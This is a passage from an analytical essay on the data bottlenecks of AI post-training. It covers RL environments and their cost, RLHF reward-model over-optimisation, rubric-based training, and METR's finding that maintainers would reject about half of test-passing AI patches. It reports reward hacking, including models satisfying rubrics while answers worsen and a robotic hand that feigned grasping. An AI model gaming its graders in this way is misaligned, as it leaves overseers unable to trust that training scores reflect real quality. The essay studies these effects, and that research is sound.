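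None of these experiments varied the number of problems. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 150 studies. It classes the task pool and the environment among the factors that mostly determine the ceiling, and the loss function and data reuse among those that mostly determine speed. Li, Zhao and colleagues thought a better grader could affect both the ceiling and speed, but they ran no experiments to test their classification.

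It can also be hard to tell whether there is a ceiling at all. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the ceiling, A, can't be estimated reliably until a run is long enough to level off. Most of its runs were too short, so it fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This line has no ceiling, so every improvement has a finite compute equivalent. On a short run, the line and a curve that levels off may both fit well, but only the line guarantees that a compute equivalent exists. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both kinds of curve on later parts of training and found that their reliability varied with the mix of training tasks and the subject of the test.

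### New tasks against more practice on old ones

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose performance had levelled off after other researchers trained it for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on a large, varied set of problems. Continuing that training raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead on 400 new environments raised the score by 3.37 points, with less than a third as much compute.

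If gains from the old problems had stayed proportional to compute, matching the 3.37-point gain would have taken more than 20 times the compute spent on the new environments. With gains levelling off, it would take even more, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

Each of the 400 environments is a program that can generate as many problems as training needs. In the sorting environment, the program generates a list of numbers, prompts the model to sort it without running code, and compares the answer with the output of an ordinary sorting program. Training starts with short lists, which get longer whenever the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right. This keeps the pass rate away from 0% and 100%, so the environment doesn't run out of useful problems the way a fixed set does.

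The comparison doesn't isolate the value of variety, because only the new training adjusted its difficulty. But Zeng and colleagues also trained models on different numbers of environments. The models trained on more environments consistently did better on 50 kinds of problem left out of training.

An endless supply of sorting problems adds quantity, and harder ones may add quality, but neither adds coverage. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more tasks under one set of rules can't replace practice under different rules, because an agent also has to learn how to adapt when the rules and interfaces change. It is a position paper, and the evidence on how much variety helps comes from elsewhere:

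- *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of synthesised environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Progress slowed after about 500. The gain also depended heavily on the test: web search went from 7% to 47%, and database work from 4.8% to 19.9%.
- *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which it takes as a sign of diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

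Larger collections of environments usually contain more training tasks, so results like these can mix the effect of variety with the effect of quantity. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, kept total compute fixed while increasing the number of types of visual environment, in which a small model had to work from images, up to 200. Performance didn't rise steadily, and at some points it fell.

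Part of the reason was that training on one environment could undo progress on another. A single model trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower on average than separate models trained on one environment each. When text descriptions replaced the images, the loss was only 1.3%. Zhu and colleagues then chose 30 environments that together covered 72 abilities, avoiding near-duplicates and pairs that had conflicting effects on the model. Training on those 30 gave better results than training on all 200.

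At a fixed compute budget, the value of another environment depends on which ones the developer already has, so a forecaster can't estimate the total value of a set of environments by multiplying their number by an average. Another environment can even have negative value, which makes adding it equivalent to losing compute.

### What tasks cost, and how much compute they use

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, and rarely as high as $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by 4 or 5. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

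The main difficulty was making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. One researcher worried about contractors using language models to do their work, and another complained about buggy, hastily generated copies of websites that were useless for training. Demand was growing for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and for longer tasks that require moving between several programs. Interest in mathematics tasks may have been shrinking. They are easy to make, but one founder said that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other skills.

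Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue that developers should pay more per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion, but the calculation is easy to check. It assumes that an attempt will soon take 500,000 tokens, that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output:

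500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

If the developer uses each task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400 per task. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, which they considered typical in August 2025, it would cost $480. They concluded that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient, and predicted that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars.

Suppose a developer can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000. Training on either takes $2,400 of compute, so the totals are $2,500 and $3,400. The better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it, which seems plausible if many cheap tasks are broken or easy to cheat.

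The answer changes if compute is cheaper. The $15 is a selling price, which measures the cost only if the developer could otherwise have sold that computing time to customers. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a guess of $10 to $1,000 per run for RL on a hard software task. At the low end, five uses cost $50, so the two totals are $150 and $1,050, and the model must learn seven times as much from the better task.

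Erdil and colleagues describe data and compute as complements, meaning that a developer who spends heavily on one and neglects the other wastes most of the money. If they are right, data can't easily be converted into effective compute. A developer that doubles its RL compute but not its spending on tasks would get less than the full benefit, and a single multiplier would not reflect the shortfall.

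### Spending on environments and on compute

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. The ratio is about 5%, but it compares spending at two different companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025. If that also doubled in 2026, $1 billion would be about 12% of Anthropic's own spending on training compute.

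Estimates for all kinds of training data are rougher. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue alone at more than $1.4 billion. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, cites investors and insiders who guessed that developers were spending over $10 billion a year on data, with nearly all of it coming from about five companies. Transformer says more cautiously that developers' spending on outside data rose sharply over two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. These figures show fast growth, but they cover different things and don't give a reliable growth rate.

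Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A developer that increases RL compute tenfold without a matching increase in tasks has to reuse its existing tasks more, which brings it closer to the most it can gain from them.

Redwood Research thinks that better environments drove a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that buying more of them will therefore probably continue the trend rather than speed it up. If some past software progress came from rapidly growing payments to human task-builders, forecasters can't treat it as a pure measure of what researchers can achieve through better ideas. In that case, AI researchers could keep up the same pace only if they could also take over the task-building.

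### One environment per weakness, or skills that transfer

The number of environments developers need depends on how well skills learned in one transfer to others. The shortage may be temporary if a few thousand varied environments can teach models to learn new tasks quickly, but if every weakness needs its own environment, developers will have to keep building them with no obvious end.

Richard Ngo (2020), an AI researcher, gave an early version of the pessimistic view in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. Systems trained on chess, Go and StarCraft became very good at those games without becoming generally intelligent. He inferred that environments which push a system towards general intelligence might be rare. Humans evolved general intelligence in an environment that nobody designed for it. Ngo thought this was weak evidence that such environments are common, because any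 species able to ask how common they are must have evolved in one, even if they are rare.

One commenter objected that environments weren't holding research back, since Go already had simulators and many existing games remained unsolved. Ngo replied that he was concerned with the coming decades. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the compute, and algorithms ten years ahead of their time, would know what to train on. The commenter was describing a situation in which researchers had more tasks than they had compute to practise them. Developers who now pay up to $2,000 for a single task are in a different position. However, the success of language models persuaded Ngo that the choice of environment mattered less than he had thought.

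Recent experiments don't fully support either side. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its performance on every other task.

They also asked whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. This matters for converting RL gains into effective compute, because if the model already succeeds occasionally, a developer with a reliable grader can replace the training with repeated attempts. On most tests, and especially in mathematics, the trained models did better on the first attempt but solved fewer problems than the original model when each had 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task where the original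 Qwen model rarely succeeded, the trained model solved more problems both on the first attempt (9.9% against 3.8%) and within 1,024 attempts (51% against 34%).

When Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question, down from 3.24 before training. Yet 12.7% of its answers took an approach that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those approaches may not have been new, since one that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to RL strengthening the strategies that worked in training. This helps with a new task that needs the same strategies, but hurts if it crowds out others that the task requires.

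Tom Davidson expects data to slow progress only moderately. He told Transformer that an AI system able to learn AI research, law and drug discovery would probably have an efficient general way of learning that it could apply to other fields. This argument doesn't require individual skills to transfer. Dwarkesh Patel instead expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues concern the transfer of particular skills and provide little evidence about whether a better learning method is achievable.

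### AI systems that build environments

If AI can build environments, developers can use compute to produce tasks, and environments come closer to meeting the reproducibility condition. There is already a lot of research on this. *SPADE* (2026) describes several projects, including Endless Terminals, which automatically generated 3,255 command-line tasks and checked that they worked. Models trained on these tasks also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate benchmark.

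Builders can also make more environments by reusing parts they already have. *CompoWorld* (2026) combines reusable services into larger environments. There are 230,300 ways to choose four services from 50, and about 3.9 million ways to choose four from 100. But every combination draws on the same set of services, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the range of skills they can teach.

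*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to make existing environments harder, partly by adding subtasks that depend on one another. On one benchmark, this cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 87% to 29%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 83% to 6%. In all nine comparisons, models fine-tuned on attempts from the harder versions did better than models fine-tuned on attempts from the originals. So a set of tasks that a strong model has nearly exhausted can sometimes be made useful again without inventing new ones.

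In *EnvHarness* (2026), a model modified environments to target weaknesses described in plain language. The modified environments improved results on a software benchmark more than the same number of unmodified environments or other generated ones. In the tests across different models, the same model built the environments and learned from them, but it did so by collecting written advice to look up later, and its parameters didn't change.

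Redwood Research was more cautious about frontier training. In 2025 it guessed that building a good new class of environments takes human engineers a few days, and that AI systems might be able to do most of it unaided in about three years. It expected AI's contribution to grow before then, so any acceleration would be gradual. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for frontier developers. He told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce experts, such as the few people best at finding ways to attack AI systems, and that rushing it produces "slop".

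Automatic construction also moves some of the difficulty to the grader. Li and colleagues note that in self-play with language models, someone still has to provide whatever decides which answers are correct, and that answers a model labels for itself can become less accurate as the problems get harder. The calendar bug shows the limits of grading by program. Many different fixes could pass the tests and get the same score, but an experienced engineer would prefer one that keeps the code simple and easy to change.

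## Human feedback and expert judgement

An engineer who prefers the simpler of two fixes to the calendar program applies a standard that the program's tests don't include. Most training data shows a model how to do a task, while feedback also defines what counts as doing it well. Without such a standard, a developer can generate many attempts from a model but can't tell which to keep.

### From comparisons to a reward model

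Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers.
2. Have it write two answers to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better. Repeat this for thousands of pairs.
3. Train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the first model's answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.

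The reward model typically treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The third step is needed because reinforcement learning requires scores for an enormous number of answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that collecting them from people during training would cost too much. RLHF therefore already uses compute to extend a limited number of human judgements to many more answers. The benefit can be large. Human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model that hadn't had comparable training.

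### When optimisation outruns the judgements

A reward model can predict most human choices and still fail when a developer optimises against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers, in which the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as length.

| Answer | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
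|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks A above B, so it looks sound if the model rarely writes answers like C. Strong optimisation then makes C common, although it is the worst of the three answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

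They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score, R, followed a different formula for each:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

- d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
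- α sets how much the gold score gains from each unit of distance at first.
- β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into that gain.

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula can be written in terms of n, the number of answers, which is roughly proportional to compute. The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

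| Answers per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 |

With these constants, generating 60,000 answers takes 600 times as much compute as generating 100 and gives a slightly worse result. Past the peak, more compute makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

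A developer can avoid the loss by stopping at the peak and leaving the extra compute unused. But the reward model's score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so finding the peak takes further judgements from the people the reward model is meant to imitate. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the peak.

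### How many judgements it takes

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. By contrast, a second pass over ordinary text is worth almost as much as new text.

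Compute did help when it went into larger reward models, which made better use of the same comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal prediction error are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that error through size or data. If that holds, a finite amount of extra compute can substitute for additional comparisons over some range, much as it can for additional text in the Chinchilla formula.

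Collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes should help too. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

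Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 series. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer ones and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory gives the largest achievable gain as roughly

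σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p reflects how far judgements about one prompt carry over to others. The formula resembles the one for picking the best of many random draws, where each extra draw helps less than the one before.

The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If a developer has few comparisons, extra optimisation doesn't help, so the exchange rate between the two isn't finite. In best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so the number of answers worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer with ten times the compute for sampling needs about ten times the comparisons to make full use of it.

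Even then, the gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the measured peaks with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

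Neither experiment used human judges. People make systematic mistakes, which more data won't average out. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

### Using models as judges

If human comparisons are the limit, a developer can use a model to make them instead. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses it to decide which of two answers is better. The developer can then generate as many comparisons as its compute allows, so M no longer depends on human labour. But the comparisons reflect how the model interprets the principles. If it consistently treats confidence as honesty, training on more comparisons will reinforce that error.

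A rubric is an expert's list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A model checks each answer against the list, which lets developers use reinforcement learning in fields such as medicine, where a program can't check the answer. Once the expert has written the rubric, developers can use compute to apply it to any number of attempts.

Over-optimisation also happens when models are trained on rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical rubrics and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark. The score on an independent measure of quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Meanwhile, the score from the kind of grader used in training rose to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

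*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The first is that the grader wrongly decides that an answer meets a criterion, an error that stronger graders make less often. The second is that the rubric is incomplete, even though the grader applies it correctly. A model can then include every listed point while its answers become less accurate, less relevant or more long-winded. Even with strong graders, the trained model beat the original under the rubric but lost to it when similar judges compared their answers without a rubric.

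That result is partly encouraging for conversion. The judges without a rubric were also models, and they detected faults that the rubric had missed, so compute can supply some of the missing judgement. But training against those judges may not be safe, since optimisation might then exploit their weaknesses too.

Another option is to use more compute on each judgement. A grader can reason at length before it gives a score, or write its own rubric and apply it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes early work in which longer reasoning improved reward models. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) considers writing a new rubric for every answer too inefficient for large-scale training. It also argues that a grader's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy among the best answers, because optimisation selects those. As models approach expert level,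 only experts, or graders as good as experts, can tell the best answers apart.

There is little evidence on how closely model graders agree with experts, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives one comparison. It audited a coding benchmark using both an AI-assisted process and human reviewers, and both found the same broad kinds of fault. However, the human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted process. Such tests accept bad solutions, which is a serious fault in a grader used for training.

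### What maintainers reject

The best evidence on how automatic grading compares with expert judgement comes from programming. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI researchers shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether their models were really improving. As evidence, he says that human maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to check each solution.

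The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

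The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook it if a patch didn't include new tests, which made the standard easier for the AI patches to meet.

To see how consistent the reviews were, METR also submitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

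After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of these patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a forecaster couldn't use a single correction factor even for these three Python projects.

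METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are extrapolations, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

The study supports Reed's figure but only part of his argument. He describes the graders as AI, though they were ordinary test programs. He also suggests that benchmark scores can rise without any rise in the share of patches that maintainers would merge, but in METR's data both rose. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, though the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

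METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The models are also old by now. The LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* includes the objection that the sample ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in which many users noticed a jump in quality.

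Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and its small check found an exception in only 1 of 27 problems. If exceptions are more common than that, METR underestimated how many AI patches maintainers would accept overall, but its finding about patches that passed the tests would still hold.

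### The supply of experts

Developers can build maintainers' standards into a grader, but doing so takes a lot of expert time. FrontierCode is a benchmark that tests whether code is good enough to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote tests and rubrics that cover style and scope as well as correctness. The current version has 150 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which implies over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, each task would cost at least $4,000 in labour, twice the usual top price for an RL task.

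Maintainers also judge AI-written patches every day without payment from AI developers, but those judgements often provide little to learn from. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had closed most of the patches they marked as low-quality AI work without comment or review. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found a similar lack of recorded reasons for rejecting security patches. A rejection without a reason doesn't show whether the code was wrong, the style was poor or the maintainer had no time. It may also reflect who wrote the patch. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 reviewers were less willing to accept a cleanup of existing code without further explanation if an AI had written it, and 21 were more willing. The order and wording of the questions may have exaggerated the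 difference.

Some fields have few experts. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers", or specialists in such attacks, to hire. Recording experts at work wouldn't solve the problem yet, because the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods.

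Tom Davidson replies that "the market economy will find a way." Higher pay can quickly draw experts away from other work, as it has with the former bankers who build financial models for OpenAI, but it can't quickly increase the number of people with ten years' experience of attacking AI systems.

AI assistance can help each expert produce more. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson expects AI systems to write sophisticated tests and rubrics, with human experts contributing for as long as they have something to add. The gain depends on how much of the work an expert can delegate. Suppose a task takes an expert 40 hours to create, including 36 hours of writing code, drafting criteria and checking for errors. If AI takes over all 36, the expert can create ten times as many tasks in the same time. The expert spends the other four hours deciding what a good result is, and more compute can't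 raise the gain beyond tenfold unless AI also takes over some of that work.

The shortage should be least severe in AI research. AI companies already employ many of the leading experts, and Davidson points out that the companies can watch their models do the actual work, study what goes wrong and adjust the training. To train models in law or medicine, they have to hire outside experts to judge the models' work.

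## Real-world interaction and data that do not yet exist

Doctors and lawyers learned much of what they know from years of dealing with patients, clients and judges. An AI company can pay them to write tasks and grade answers, but it can't buy a record of that experience if nobody made one, and some of the experience an AI system would need hasn't happened yet.

Data about the real world can be missing for three reasons:

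- **The data are private or unrecorded.** The work happens every day, but companies keep the records to themselves or nobody makes any.
- **The data take time to produce.** Anyone who wants to know whether a drug slows ageing has to wait while people age.
- **The data depend on choices people haven't made.** Nobody knows how customers will respond to a product before someone offers it to them.

More compute, more money and a better learner (one that needs less data to acquire a skill) help with these shortages to different degrees.

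| Why the data are missing | More compute | More money | A better learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or unrecorded | Helps little | Pays for recordings or access | Needs fewer recordings |
| Slow to produce | Helps where a simulator is accurate | Pays for more trials at once | Needs fewer trials, but each takes as long |
| Dependent on future choices | Predicts only what past behaviour reveals | Pays for trial launches | Learns faster once people have chosen |

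### Reed's argument

Tom Reed's essay of May 2026 is the fullest case that these shortages would hold AI back. He argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields, for four reasons:

1. AI systems get good at most things only by practising them.
2. In most fields, AI companies have no record of the work itself to practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency doesn't help where there are no relevant data.
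4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fill the gap.

It follows that AI would have to learn most jobs by doing them out in the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed takes the unevenness of AI abilities as evidence that models need practice. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, which says an engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix one observed weakness. If general ability carried over easily, developers wouldn't need to fix weaknesses one by one. Cheng and colleagues' mixed results from training on mathematics partly support him.

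Programming is unusual because a program is text, so public code archives contain the work itself. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second large round of funding). The internet has plenty of advice about raising money, but Reed compares training on it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says language models write convincing advice about Dominion, a card game with a lot of published strategy, but aren't good at winning it.

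To show how much a missing record matters, he imagines teaching AI to program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At an assumed $50 an hour, 20 billion hours would cost $1 trillion for programming alone.

His point about sample efficiency is that it multiplies the value of existing data. If a learner becomes 1,000 times more efficient, it can learn as much from ten hours of recordings as it previously could from 10,000, but it still can't learn from recordings that don't exist.

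Reed doubts simulation for two reasons. The first is his point about the maintainers, that passing a test doesn't prove real skill. The second is that some information doesn't exist until people act, an idea he takes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. They held that markets bring out knowledge that no planner could collect beforehand. Reed calls this part of his case speculative, and describes the claim that companies lack the data as partly a guess.

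The multiplication is sound, but few fields have exactly zero relevant data. Even a finished spreadsheet gives clues to how someone built it, and a company that has no data now can start collecting some. So even if Reed is right that AI must go outside the data centre to learn most jobs, how long it then takes to learn them depends on how much data it needs.

### Davidson's reply

In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game if it trains on that game. The Transformer was designed to process language but also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson also cites human learning, which evolved among hunters on the savannah and which people now use to learn string theory.

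Davidson therefore accepts that the networks in the data centre would be poor at most jobs. He expects automated researchers to discover a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, or less. AI companies would then apply it to small amounts of real data from each job.

Reed anticipated this argument, asking how researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. A data centre may lack the range of problems that evolution had.

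Davidson's answer is to test for transfer between very different digital tasks. Researchers would develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or an awkward government computer system. They would keep revising it until it transferred well, and try it on a few physical tasks too. He thinks an algorithm that transfers between such different digital tasks would probably also transfer to another very different kind of task. Evolution did not select human learning for its ability to transfer to physics, but AI companies could aim for transfer and measure it.

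This partly answers Reed's question, because digital work is varied enough to expose an algorithm that suits only programming. But a learner can restart most digital tasks, repeat them thousands of times and see the result quickly, which is often impossible in physical and commercial work. An algorithm selected on such tasks might rely on quick results and perform badly when each attempt takes a month. Researchers could test for this by delaying the results of digital tasks or limiting the number of attempts, though they would have to know which features of real work to imitate.

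Davidson's examples are also stronger evidence for transfer than for data efficiency. AlphaZero's algorithm carried over from chess to Go, but both games have complete rules and allow unlimited practice. The Transformer carried over to many fields but needed a large new dataset in each. Of the three, only human learning combines wide transfer with small amounts of data. This proves that the combination is possible, but is little evidence of how hard it is to find. Ngo's caution about environments applies here too, since only a species whose learning extends to physics would ask how hard such learning is to find.

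### The gap between models and people

In a footnote, the Forethought essay estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. A rough check supports the lower figure. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million in 20 years, while Arcee's Trinity models trained on 17 trillion tokens.

Training recipes that get more out of limited text have closed only a little of this gap. Even if Q Labs' tenfold gain held at frontier scale, frontier models would still need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person.

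Counting tokens exaggerates, in some ways, how much more data language models need than people do. People also learn from sight, sound and touch, and they inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped. A language model covers far more subjects than anyone could study. For forecasting automation, the more useful measure is how much extra data a trained model needs to learn one new job.

Davidson describes four routes to a more efficient learner:

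- Better methods of training from scratch. He isn't sure these would reach human efficiency, because it is unclear how much they have improved so far.
- Better in-context learning, in which a model learns from material it has just read without changing its parameters. This already takes much less data than training does, but it is less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over such long periods. Davidson thinks it would have to let models build on stored internal representations as well as words.
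- Synthetic data derived from a small amount of real data.
- A search for entirely new approaches, with many automated researchers working in parallel.

He expects some combination to succeed. The first three extend work already under way, but none has yet nearly closed the gap, so this step of his argument is a forecast of what automated researchers would achieve.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

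Suppose they succeed, and AI can learn a job from as much experience as a person needs. Forethought estimates that recording 1,000 people in each job for four months would then provide about 300 years of experience. The exact figure is 4,000 person-months, or 333 years, which at 40 hours a week is nearly 700,000 hours of recordings.

Collecting that much data is plausible. If each person received $10,000 for wearing a camera and sharing their screen, recording 1,000 people in one job would cost $10 million. Covering a thousand different jobs would cost $10 billion and involve a million people. AI companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

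However, 333 years of parallel recordings are different from one long career, because no recording lasts more than four months. None follows a two-year construction project from the first drawing to the final inspection. Recordings of tax accountants from June to September might not include anyone preparing a return under a spring deadline. The recordings also don't show what would have happened if people had acted differently, which a learner often discovers only by trying.

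Reed gave Transformer a less optimistic version of the same plan, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates their work and answers the AI's questions. He thinks that it would take months to gather enough data to begin, that the first attempt to use the data would fail, and that researchers would then have to learn how to handle this kind of data. These delays could add several years. Davidson agrees that some jobs would take AI longer to learn, because only one person does them and AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

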